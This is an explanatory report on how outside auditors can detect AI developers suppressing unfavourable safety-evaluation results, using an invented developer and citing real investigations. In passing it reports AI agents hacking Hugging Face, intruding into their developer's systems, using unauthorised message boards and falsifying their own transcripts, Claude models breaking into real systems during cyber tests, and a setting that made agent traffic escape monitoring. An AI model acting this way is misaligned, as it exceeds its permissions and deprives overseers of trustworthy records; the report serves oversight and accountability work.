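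An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the company with access similar to an employee's. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026), a paper led by the research organisation GovAI, the first embedded assessment of an AI developer's internal systems took place in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. The employee found that changing a single setting made the system mislabel an agent's traffic, which made that traffic much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A subpoena for records of known monitoring flaws would not have revealed it, because no such record existed.

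Evidence can also pass from one investigator to another. Charnock and colleagues cite a federal court order requiring the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A developer may therefore be reluctant to show a hired auditor something that an attorney general could later obtain. They suggest that evaluators agree to notify the developer of any legal demand, where the law allows, and to seek confidential treatment for sensitive material. The agreement should also preserve the evaluators' right to report wrongdoing.

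### Six days at OpenAI

Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face hack, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August 2026. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the data.

OpenAI set the period in scope as 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose these dates because a model had first gained administrator access to the software cache on 26 June and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. This period excluded agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training, which had begun in May, and their later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one requested by OpenAI about whether the hacking benchmark itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The questions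 did not cover whether the hack belonged to a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or how good OpenAI's own investigation was.

Other investigators can learn most from how the evidence in this case grew. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the investigators began with about 80 selected transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. They asked for more and received about 200, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face. This was sensible, but it could find only what OpenAI already knew to look for.

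The investigators could measure what was missing because they also had the message board. On their second visit, they took a random sample of messages and searched their transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They found the agent for only three of 15 messages related to the attack. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the set of about 285 transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. They already had some of these.

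That brought the total to about 1,300. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and thought that six more came from agents in the set. They concluded that they now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. During this third visit, they also learned that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. If they had stopped after the second visit, they would have published without knowing this.

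OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited the published report to 30 quoted extracts from the models' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private report, and removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. It also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made changes in response. They stated at the top of the published report that, except where noted, OpenAI had "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

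Charnock and colleagues criticise the limits on this access and the breadth of OpenAI's right to redact. Three people had six days, couldn't query the main model, couldn't retrieve data from OpenAI's infrastructure themselves, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

A further objection is that, as Wijk and colleagues acknowledge, the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. Refusing payment didn't remove that pressure, because METR depends on good relations with the companies it studies. In their defence, they stand by their substantive conclusions, and say that OpenAI answered questions openly and shared more data when asked. They also disclosed the pressure, so readers can take it into account.

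The defence is fairly convincing for an inquiry into how AI agents behaved, since OpenAI also wanted to know. It would be weaker in a suppression inquiry, where the people supplying the transcripts might be under suspicion themselves. The report also cannot show whether OpenAI hid any test results, because nobody asked the investigators to look.

### Choosing the sample

An auditor who lets the developer choose which evaluations to examine may never see the one that matters. If Northmoor's auditor picks four of the 12 evaluations in the register at random, she has a one in three chance of including the cyber test. If she picks from the decision memo, which lists only the other 11, she has no chance. If Northmoor picks, the odds depend on its honesty. With only 12 evaluations, she should examine them all and use random sampling only for the hundreds of runs they contain.

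Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, and that the developer grant requests for more unless it has a specific reason to refuse. They warn that a predictable schedule of visits gives a developer time to tidy its documents or influence what staff do, and that unannounced visits reduce this risk. Unannounced visits are harder to arrange when an evaluator first needs security clearance and a company laptop, which is one reason they prefer a permanent presence.

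However, a developer could adopt the paper's minimum recommendations without opening its release decisions to scrutiny. The paper recommends that every embedded assessment cover the monitoring of internal AI agents, the security controls on them, and whether models behave as intended. An evaluator assessing model behavior could examine test records from different checkpoints but might have no right to compare them with the decision memo. An agreement for a suppression inquiry should therefore name the register, the memo and its drafts.

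### Controlling the published text

Under the terms that METR and Redwood accepted, Northmoor could remove the score of 23 out of 50 from an auditor's report simply because it wasn't public. The auditor could state that Northmoor had made an important redaction, but readers wouldn't learn what was removed.

Charnock and colleagues propose giving the evaluator final control of the text. The developer could correct errors and redact narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, and the evaluator would say whether any redaction affected the conclusions. They cite a similar proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It would allow redactions for security, legal privilege, commercial sensitivity and other companies' confidential information, but not for findings that are merely unfavourable, so Northmoor would have to leave the score in.

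Two of these grounds need tighter wording in a suppression inquiry. A company could call almost any bad test result commercially sensitive. It could also route discussion of it through its lawyers and claim that the messages were privileged. The agreement could prevent some disputes by stating that scores, thresholds, dates and the number of runs can never be redacted on commercial grounds.

The paper also discusses an exit clause, which lets the developer block publication of the findings while still disclosing that the assessment took place. This might persuade a nervous company to take part in a pilot, but it would also let the company block the findings of an inquiry into whether it suppresses bad results.

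### Recording refusals

A developer can have good reasons to refuse a request. For example, Northmoor might not want working attack code to leave the company. The auditor can often get what she needs by asking for something narrower, such as the scores and timestamps, or by reading the full log on a company computer.

She should record each refusal when it happens, with the date, the exact request, the person who refused, the reason, any substitute offered and the conclusion that the refusal weakens. METR and Redwood's published timeline includes a similar record of a request and OpenAI's response. On 3 August, METR and Redwood proposed a broader set of data but offered to continue without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted the offer, saying that the full set would need substantial extra time.

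*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should draw an adverse inference, as established auditing standards allow, when a company refuses access without adequate justification. It also calls for a fair process for resolving disputes. If Northmoor refused to produce the cyber log without explanation, the auditor would be justified in reporting that it couldn't confirm the system card's claims about cyber risk. The refusal wouldn't prove that the log contained a bad score.

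### How much concealment an audit can detect

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can support. The costs are loose estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Concealment it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents | Any intentional concealment |
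| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Cherry-picked results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Long-running concealment, and problems in areas outside the sample |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including selective disclosure | Entirely new methods of evasion |

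In January 2026 the paper recommended AAL-1 as the baseline for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It said the two highest levels were not yet feasible. By the paper's own account, auditors working at AAL-1 would take most of a company's statements on trust and would miss deliberate suppression.

These levels describe routine audits, in which nobody knows beforehand where to look. An inquiry is easier when it starts from a specific allegation. If an employee tells Northmoor's auditor that Larch solved 23 of 50 cyber tasks, the auditor can ask for the log of that test and compare it with the memo without inspecting every computer the company owns. She would need much broader access to conclude that Northmoor had hidden nothing else.

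The investigation at OpenAI doesn't exactly match any level. It was shorter than a typical AAL-1 audit, but the investigators read unredacted transcripts and questioned nine researchers in some depth, which is more access than AAL-1 normally provides.

### The September 2026 commitments

In September 2026 Amodei said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised an outside team ongoing access, desks at Anthropic, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk assessors. Altman then committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators employee-like access.

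Charnock and colleagues report these promises, but the two assessments they describe, at Anthropic in March and at OpenAI in July and August, took place earlier. Their account ends in September, so it does not cover what either company did next. An auditor who wants to rely on a commitment should ask for the signed agreement, the evaluators' names and start date, the record of refused requests and the first report. She should also check whether the agreement covers release decisions, since a team hired to test agent monitoring could work at the company for a year without reading a decision memo.

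## Finding every evaluation that was run

Northmoor's auditor can spot the missing cyber test by comparing the evaluation register with the decision memo. However, the evaluation team keeps the register, so a test nobody entered would be missing from both documents. To find such a test, she has to make her own list of the tests Northmoor ran, using records the evaluation team didn't write.

### Checking in the right direction

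Financial auditors check a company's accounts in two directions. To check whether recorded sales are real, an auditor picks some from the accounts and looks for the order, delivery note and payment behind each one. Auditors call this vouching. To check whether any sales are missing from the accounts, the auditor starts with the delivery notes and looks for each one in the accounts. Auditors call this tracing. Vouching can expose an invented sale but not a missing one, because the auditor picks only from recorded sales.

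The same rule appears in *AS 2315*, an audit sampling standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the audits of companies listed in the United States. An auditor can't detect omitted items by sampling the recorded ones, and has to select from a source that includes the omissions. The standard suggests using later payments to find unrecorded purchases, and shipping documents to find unrecorded sales.

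For Larch, vouching means following a score from the system card back through the summary to the raw log. If all the reported results match their logs, the auditor knows those results are accurate but has learned nothing about unreported ones. Tracing might start with a record that checkpoint 7 ran on Northmoor's computers for six hours one night, and the auditor then looks for the register entry that accounts for it. A completeness test does this for every such record.

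Outside reviewers have sometimes had only the developer's report to work from. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August 2026 report for METR, using only Anthropic's internal version of it. They disclosed this at the start of the review and expected future reviews to have different terms. A careful reader of such a report can find a weak argument or ask why an obvious test is missing, but can't discover a test if the report contains no hint of it.

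Checks on whether developers follow their own rules are even rarer. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) reported that outside assurance was largely limited to narrow technical claims, such as what a model can do, and that there was little evidence it covered compliance with safety frameworks.

### What a run leaves behind

Large models run on shared machines. The software that manages these machines records who used them and when, mainly so that the company can schedule work and divide the bill. Staff also leave traces when they order, plan and discuss a test. The table lists the most common traces, though companies differ in what they record and how long they keep it.

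| Trace | What it usually records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster job log (the record of work on the company's shared computers) | Job number, user, start and end times, final status | Tests on rented machines or laptops; often the name of the test |
| Model-access log | Who loaded or queried which checkpoint, and when | The purpose; use of copies stored elsewhere |
| Evaluation-software log | Test name, settings, checkpoint, score | Tests that staff ran with other programs; runs that crashed early |
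| Contractor invoices | Paid outside work, with dates | In-house and unpaid tests; details, if one line covers several tests |
| Outside testers' files | Tests, results, letters to and from the developer | In-house tests; sometimes the exact checkpoint |
| Calendars | Planned tests, review meetings, people invited | Tests that needed no meeting; whether a planned test took place |
| Workplace chat | Informal tests, first reactions to a score | Spoken conversations; messages that staff deleted |

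The cluster log is a better starting point than the evaluation-software log because a separate team with no stake in the scores usually maintains it. The evaluation-software log contains the most detail, but the evaluation team usually controls it, and anyone who left a run out of the register could have deleted that log too.

Records held by another company are even harder for a developer's staff to alter. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations during cyber tests. All three incidents involved test environments from Irregular, an outside evaluation company, which began its own investigation. An auditor could ask both companies for their records of such a test and compare them.

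Anthropic also says it "generally" stores the traces of its benchmark tests. If a developer kept no transcript, an auditor may learn of a run only from a job log, an invoice or a record of network traffic.

### Deciding which runs to count

Anthropic's review also illustrates how an exact count can be incomplete. The company searched 141,006 evaluation runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. On 30 July 2026, it reported three incidents, the earliest from April. US Congress member Casar (2026) complained in a letter of 2 September that Anthropic hadn't fully explained which period, models and types of evaluation those runs covered, or whether it could now confirm that there were no other incidents. He also asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments.

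The original scan missed a fourth incident. It had relied on AI agents to find transcripts, and they overlooked a set from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the set in August while assembling files for METR and found that it included a break-in from January 2026. The company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cyberattacks. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

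This can happen without anyone hiding anything, and Anthropic disclosed the mistake itself. Its reviewers had to judge which runs might have had internet access before they could search them, and nobody could tell from the total of 141,006 that this judgement was wrong. The wider search found all four known incidents, which is some evidence that it works. But its designers already knew about those incidents, so the result is weaker evidence that the search would find an unfamiliar one.

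Northmoor's auditor should therefore define her list by facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion of a run. She can ask for every job that loaded any version of Larch between the day Northmoor saved the first checkpoint and the day it released the model. She can then remove the training jobs and ordinary staff use herself. If she asked for "all safety evaluations" instead, someone at Northmoor would decide which runs counted.

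She should also run the query herself, or at least watch someone run it, because an employee who exports the log could leave out rows. Some outsiders may now be able to do this. In October 2026, following its September commitment, Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its internal tools and systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. If she has to rely on an export, she can check the job numbers for gaps. A gap may mean that someone deleted a row, or just that the export's filter removed it.

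Gomez and colleagues warn that access to technical information such as logs improves assurance but also creates security risks. The risk is fairly small at this stage, because the auditor can match most records using only the checkpoint, time, job number and final status. She doesn't yet need the test questions or the model's answers.

### Matching the records

Two records that share a job number almost certainly describe the same job. Many records don't include one, especially invoices and calendar entries, so the auditor has to match those by model version and time:

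1. She converts every time to one time zone and checks what each source means by it. An invoice may carry the date of the bill, weeks after the test.
2. She replaces nicknames with exact checkpoints. Staff might call the same file "Larch-7", "the December build" and "the candidate". A checksum, a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents, shows whether two names refer to the same file.
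3. She matches records by job number where she can, and otherwise by checkpoint and overlapping times.
4. She examines whatever is left by hand, including register entries that match no job.

If she misses a match, she wastes time on a run that Northmoor did register. A false match is worse, because it can hide an omission. Suppose staff ran the same test on checkpoints 6 and 7 one afternoon and registered only the run on checkpoint 6. If she matched by date and test name alone, she could pair that entry with the job for checkpoint 7, and the unregistered run would appear to be the one on checkpoint 6, which is older and less important.

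Wijk and colleagues ran into both problems when they investigated the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI's transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated the action times and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. They also missed some matches. OpenAI searched in more detail and traced six of the 15 attack-related messages to their authors, twice as many as the investigators had.

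### The 12 missing jobs

Northmoor's cluster log contains 200 evaluation jobs for Larch, each a single run. The register lists 188 runs under its 12 evaluations. Each of those runs matches a different job in the log, which leaves 12 jobs missing from the register.

The auditor could undercount the jobs missing from the register by subtracting its 188 entries from the 200 jobs. If ten of those entries had matched no job, perhaps because an outside tester ran the evaluations elsewhere, 22 jobs would be missing from the register, but subtraction would still give 12.

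She looks up each of the 12 jobs:

- Seven crashed at once, before the model had answered a question.
- Three tested the evaluation software, using a few practice questions to check that the scoring worked.
- Two were finished runs of a biological-misuse test on checkpoint 7, the release candidate.

The ten crashes and software checks produced no evidence about Larch's safety, so leaving them out of the register did no harm. But the auditor should establish this from the records rather than from what staff call the jobs. A job labelled "debug" that ran for five hours on the release candidate probably wasn't a software check. She should also separate jobs that failed from jobs that a person cancelled. Staff may have stopped a test because of its early results, and a list that records only whether each job finished would group that test with the crashes.

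Sometimes the output of a job no longer exists. The PCAOB's standard has a useful rule for missing documents. The auditor considers whether her conclusion would change if the missing item turned out to be bad. If it would, she looks for other evidence and considers what the absence implies about the honesty of the people in charge. Missing output from either of the biology runs could change the whole inquiry, while missing output from a job that crashed after ten seconds would change nothing.

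The two runs' absence from the register doesn't yet prove suppression, because an engineer may have forgotten to enter them. That couldn't have happened if Northmoor's register recorded each job automatically. The auditor still has to read the raw logs to learn the runs' results.

### Why a sample isn't enough

An auditor with little time might pick 60 of the 200 jobs at random and check whether each is in the register. That sounds thorough, but it would miss both biology runs almost half the time. The chance that the sample leaves out one of them is 140 in 200. If it does, 199 other jobs remain, of which 139 are outside the sample, so the chance that it leaves out the other run too is 139 in 199:

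$$P(\text{miss both}) = \frac{140}{200} \times \frac{139}{199} \approx 0.49$$

She would therefore find at least one of the runs only about 51% of the time. To raise that to 95%, she would have to check 155 of the 200 jobs.

The omissions she does find could also mislead her. About 99% of such samples would include at least one of the 12 missing jobs, but in roughly 48% of samples, every missing job she found would be a crash or a software check. She might then reasonably conclude that Northmoor's register leaves out only trivial runs.

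Suppose instead that all 60 jobs turn out to be in the register. If a share *p* of a very long log is missing from it, the chance of drawing 60 registered jobs in a row is (1 − *p*)^60. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.049$$

So up to about 5% of the jobs could be missing even though she found no gap. For a log of 200 jobs, the bound is slightly lower, at eight jobs, or 4%. A developer that had omitted only two biology runs would pass the check 49% of the time.

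Sampling suits ordinary accounts better than safety evaluations, because an auditor can often tolerate a few small errors in accounts, whereas a single hidden test result can be enough to change a release decision. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine an item individually when they can't justify accepting the risk that a sample would miss it. The *Thematic review* from the FRC, Britain's audit regulator, describes examining every item as a recognised alternative to sampling.

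A computer can match 200 rows in a moment, so the auditor should match the full lists and save sampling for work that a person has to do, such as reading transcripts to check that the register describes the 188 registered runs correctly.

### Estimating what no list shows

Matching can find a run only if at least one source recorded it. An engineer who questions a model by hand from a laptop may leave no record in the cluster log or the evaluation software. Capture-recapture can estimate how many evaluations no source recorded. Ecologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then checking what share of a second catch is marked.

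Suppose Northmoor's auditor widens her inquiry to cover all of the company's models in 2026 and to include informal tests. She counts each evaluation once, however many times staff ran it. She finds 120 evaluations in the workplace chat and 90 in the calendars, and 72 appear in both. She has therefore seen 120 + 90 − 72 = 138 evaluations.

The chat mentions 72 of the 90 evaluations in the calendars, or 80%. If an evaluation's presence in a calendar makes it neither more nor less likely to come up in chat, then the chat should also mention 80% of all the evaluations Northmoor ran. The 120 in the chat would then be 80% of the total. If *N* is that total, *a* the number in the chat, *b* the number in the calendars and *m* the number in both, then:

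$$\frac{m}{b} = \frac{a}{N} \quad\text{so}\quad N = \frac{a \times b}{m} = \frac{120 \times 90}{72} = 150$$

About 12 evaluations would therefore be missing from both sources. Even if the assumption holds, the estimate of 150 could be too high or too low by about ten through chance alone. Wijk and colleagues used the same ratio of *m* to *b* to estimate how complete OpenAI's transcripts were.

The assumption of independence seldom holds for records inside one company. A large test with a budget and a team gets meetings and a long discussion in chat, while a quick test by one engineer may get neither. The two sources then overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimate comes out too low. To see why, write *p*₁ for the true share of evaluations that the chat mentions, *p*₂ for the share in the calendars and *p*₁₂ for the share in both. The formula then gives:

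$$\frac{(N p_1)(N p_2)}{N p_{12}} = N \times \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_{12}}$$

This equals *N* only if *p*₁₂ is *p*₁ × *p*₂. If an evaluation in one source is more likely than average to be in the other, *p*₁₂ is larger and the result falls below *N*. Suppose engineers had also run 40 quick tests without mentioning them in either place. The auditor would still count 120, 90 and 72 and estimate 150, but the true total would be 190.

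Deliberate concealment has the same effect. Someone who wants to hide a test will try to keep it out of both the chat and the calendars, so the estimate is least reliable for the tests that matter most to the investigator. The estimate of 12 unseen evaluations gives her a reason to keep looking, but she can't report that only 12 remain.

Other mistakes push the estimate up. If she failed to match 12 of the 72 evaluations that appear in both sources, perhaps because staff used different names for them, the overlap would shrink to 60 and the estimate would rise to 180. The estimate would also be far too high if she chose sources that cover different kinds of work. For example, contractor invoices and the log of in-house evaluation software might have only five evaluations in common. With 120 evaluations in one and 90 in the other, the formula would give 2,160.

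She can test the estimate against another source. Suppose files from outside testers name 25 evaluations. If the total is about 150, the 138 she has seen are 92% of it, so about 23 of the 25 should already be on her list. If only 15 are there, either the estimate is too low or the chat and calendars are poor at recording outside work. Either way, she has ten more evaluations to look up.

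## Comparing the tests run with the results reported

The auditor of Northmoor, the invented developer, now knows which tests it ran on Larch and has read the raw logs of the two biology runs missing from the register. Larch solved 58 of 100 tasks in one run and 61 in the other. The decision memo cites only a third run of the same test, in which the model solved 49. Northmoor had set an escalation threshold of 55%, the score at which it orders deeper tests before deciding on a release. The people who approved Larch therefore read about a score six points below the threshold.

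The memo's 49% figure is genuine, so checking it against its own log would reveal nothing wrong. The auditor has to compare everything the logs record about the test with what the memo and the system card report.

### Tracing each run, detail by detail

She makes a worksheet with one row for each finished run, including the two that nobody registered. From each raw log she copies the checkpoint, safeguards, elicitation, number of attempts, sample size, threshold and date. Beside each detail she writes the memo's version and then the system card's. She can then see whether a detail was omitted before the decision or only before publication.

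Many details will be vaguer in the card or absent, so for each gap she asks whether the missing detail is material. (Whether the law entitled readers to it is a separate question.)

Every statement in the middle column below could be true and still mislead. The rows are variations on the Northmoor case, not further findings about Larch.

| Detail | What the memo or card states | What the log shows |
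|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Larch solved 14 of 50 cyber tasks | Checkpoint 6 did; checkpoint 7, the release candidate, solved 23 |
| Safeguards | Larch answered 2% of dangerous biology questions | A filter blocked most answers; without it, Larch answered 60% correctly |
| Elicitation | Larch had a search tool | The tool returned errors on most tasks |
| Number of attempts | Larch solved 20% of the tasks | It had one try at each, though an attacker could keep trying |
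| Sample size | Larch solved none of the hardest tasks | Staff tried only ten |
| Threshold | Larch scored below the threshold | Staff raised the threshold after the first run |
| Date | Tests in November found nothing alarming | A December run on the same checkpoint did |

"Number of attempts" can mean how many tries the model had at each task or how many times staff ran the whole test, and the auditor needs both figures. Extra tries can raise a score enormously. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent try, its chance of solving it at least once in ten tries is:

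$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

The increase across a whole test is usually smaller, because some tasks are beyond the model however often it tries.

Results from a small sample can depend a lot on luck. By the same 95% bound that applied to the sample of 60 jobs, a model that fails all ten tasks could still have a true success rate of up to 26%. Developers also openly leave out some tasks. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, compared the tests that eight developers reported. OpenAI ran GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. Google left two tasks out of RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, because of security concerns about internet access. Neither omission is suspicious in itself, but an auditor would check that staff chose which tasks to drop before they saw the scores.

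*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, asks developers to state which scores would indicate that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether they set those scores before the test. Developers may need a separate threshold for each conclusion, because a model that scores just below the level that would indicate a dangerous capability hasn't been shown to be safe.

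### Results with and without safeguards

A company can test a model with its safeguards off to measure what it can do, such as explain how to make a weapon, or with them on to measure whether it refuses. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a post for the research group FAR.AI, found that most companies reported only one of these two kinds of test. OpenAI published both for its o1 model. Anthropic published results from "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without clearly defining the term, and Google's model card for Gemini 1.5 covered only tests with safeguards on. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1.

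Bowen and colleagues then ran their own comparison. They couldn't get versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests the model complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
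| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

Someone who saw only the first set of results would think GPT-4o and o1 equally risky, while someone who saw only the second would group o1 with Gemini 1.5 Pro, although o1 knew far more chemistry and would be more dangerous if an attacker got past its safeguards. These are old models, and Bowen and colleagues present the exercise as a demonstration rather than a formal safety evaluation, but reporting only one set of results can mislead readers about any model.

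The auditor also shouldn't assume that a model scores higher with its safeguards off. McCaslin and colleagues note that o1 did better with its safeguards on in two chemical and biological tests, and suggest that training a model not to refuse may also damage its performance. A memo should therefore give both scores.

The answer format can also hide a change. OpenAI's report on o3 included a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, in which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, suggesting that the new model was no better. OpenAI had used a version with one correct choice per question. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, report that o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35% when the test's maker, SecureBio, used a harder version that required the models to pick every correct choice. SecureBio published its recommended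 method after OpenAI's report came out, so this isn't evidence that OpenAI was hiding the improvement. But a claim that a model is no better than its predecessor needs to be checked against the test settings.

### What happens when someone reports one run of three

For Larch's biology test, the memo matches the logs on everything except the number of runs. All three used checkpoint 7 with its safeguards off, the same tools, the same 100 tasks and one try at each. Because the conditions were identical, the auditor can pool the results:

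$$\frac{49 + 58 + 61}{300} = \frac{168}{300} = 56\%$$

The pooled score is one point above the threshold. Northmoor's own rule would have required deeper tests if the memo had reported that score, so the missing runs were material.

The pooled score doesn't prove that Larch's true success rate is above 55%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 62%. Chance could also explain why the three scores differ. If a model has the same chance *p* of solving each of *n* tasks, the standard deviation of its score, a measure of how far a single run tends to land from the average, is:

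$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.56 \times 0.44}{100}} \approx 0.05$$

A single run typically differs from the average by about five points. By a chi-squared test, three runs of an unchanged model would vary at least as much as Larch's did about one time in five. Northmoor's staff therefore had no statistical reason to dismiss the 58% and 61% results as flukes, and the auditor has none to think that anything went wrong in the 49% run.

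This calculation treats all the tasks as equally hard, which they rarely are. Suppose Larch always solves 40 of the 100 tasks, never solves another 30, and has a 50% chance of solving each of the remaining 30. Its average is still 55%, but only those last 30 tasks vary between runs, so the standard deviation falls to 2.7 points. Three runs would then spread as widely as 49% to 61% less than 1% of the time, and she should look for a difference in settings that isn't obvious from the logs. She can tell which case applies by comparing the three runs task by task.

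Reporting the lowest run makes a model look safer even if every score is genuine. Suppose Larch's true rate is exactly 55%, and Northmoor always runs the test three times and reports the lowest score. The lowest of three results falls on average 0.846 standard deviations below the true rate:

$$0.55 - 0.846 \times 0.0497 \approx 0.51$$

Northmoor would report about 51% on average. That average would fall to 49% with five runs to choose from, and to 47% with ten. A model with a true rate of 60%, well above the 55% limit, would score below the limit in a single run about 13% of the time. If Northmoor reported the lowest of three runs, the model would appear to pass about 34% of the time.

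Someone who picked one of an evaluation's three runs without looking at the scores would pick the lowest a third of the time, so one such choice is weak evidence of selective reporting. If the auditor found five evaluations with three runs each and the memo cited the lowest score every time, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 243.

Staff sometimes have good reason to throw out a run, such as a broken tool. The log should then show the fault, and staff should also have thrown out any high-scoring run with the same fault. If staff kept all three runs, McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and the maximum to be the most informative figures in most cases, because even one dangerous answer can matter. For Larch's biology test, the mean was 56% and the maximum was 61%, but the memo reported neither.

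### How selective reporting distorted drug trials

Nobody has measured how often AI developers report tests selectively, because outsiders don't have full lists of the tests developers run. Researchers have measured selective reporting in medicine, where they can compare the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) files with medical journals. American drug companies must report all their mid- and late-stage trials to the FDA to get a new drug approved.

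In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues compared the trials run on 12 antidepressants with the results reported. The FDA had 74 trials on file, with 12,564 patients.

| How the trial appeared in journals | FDA judged it positive | FDA judged it negative or questionable |
|---|---|---|
| Published, in line with the FDA's view | 37 | 3 |
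| Published as though positive | – | 11 |
| Not published | 1 | 22 |

A doctor who read only the journals would have seen 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) appeared positive. In the FDA's files, 51% of the trials were positive. The drugs also looked 32% more effective overall in the published trials than in the complete set.

Some of the distortion came from articles in which each statement was accurate. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases*, which covers 105 trials including the original 74, found ten negative trials that articles presented as positive by leaving out unfavourable outcomes or swapping the main outcome with a secondary one. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* found that 32 of the original 74 trials had no article of their own. Of those 32, 23 appeared only in articles that combined several trials, and most of those articles didn't examine whether the drug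 worked better than a placebo.

Northmoor could do something similar by reporting that Larch averaged 30% across five biology tests. Although averaging repeated runs of one test gives a better estimate, this average would hide a worrying result on one test by combining it with results from four that are easy to pass.

The 2008 study couldn't determine whether the companies and researchers had failed to submit the negative trials or the journals had rejected them. Journals can't explain a gap in a system card, because developers publish system cards themselves. For AI tests, the closest equivalent to the FDA's files is the list an auditor builds from job logs and invoices.

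The problem in medicine has shrunk. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants. Journals had reported 47% of the negative trials in line with the FDA's view, up from 11% for the older drugs. In the meantime, the United States had begun to require companies to register trials and publish results. The newer drugs had only 15 negative trials, so it is hard to say how much the rules contributed.

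### What outsiders can do with public documents

A researcher or journalist with no access to Northmoor can still compare its public documents. The simplest way is to list every test in the previous system card and check whether the new card repeats, changes or drops it. A test may be dropped for ordinary reasons, such as a model becoming too good for it to measure anything, or a change in the developer's policy. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it would assess before release (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). A reader who noticed that persuasion tests were missing from later cards could find the explanation in the company's framework.

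*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a recent example of such a comparison by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared the 2026 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contamination, which happens when a model's training data includes the test material. It also found that several results had worsened. In testing by Britain's AI Security Institute, reported in the card, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The model's resistance to prompt injection, in which hidden instructions redirect a model, had also weakened.

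Anthropic had published these setbacks, so they weren't suppressed. Simula objects that the company placed them beneath a reassuring headline. Simula also found comparable setbacks in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5, and it credits Anthropic with disclosing more than its competitors about contamination and comparisons between models.

Outsiders could try to rerun a test, but Simula notes that some headline results depend on private test methods, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. Anthropic had also added a background safeguard that reduced performance on some advanced tasks without telling users. An outsider who tested the public model might therefore record a lower score than the model could achieve without the safeguard.

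Public databases make some of this work quicker. The EvalEval Coalition runs one that held about 102,000 reported results for 5,816 models in June 2026. It shows what each developer left undocumented. According to the coalition's guides, it also flags scores on the same test that aren't comparable because the developers used different questions, measures or units.

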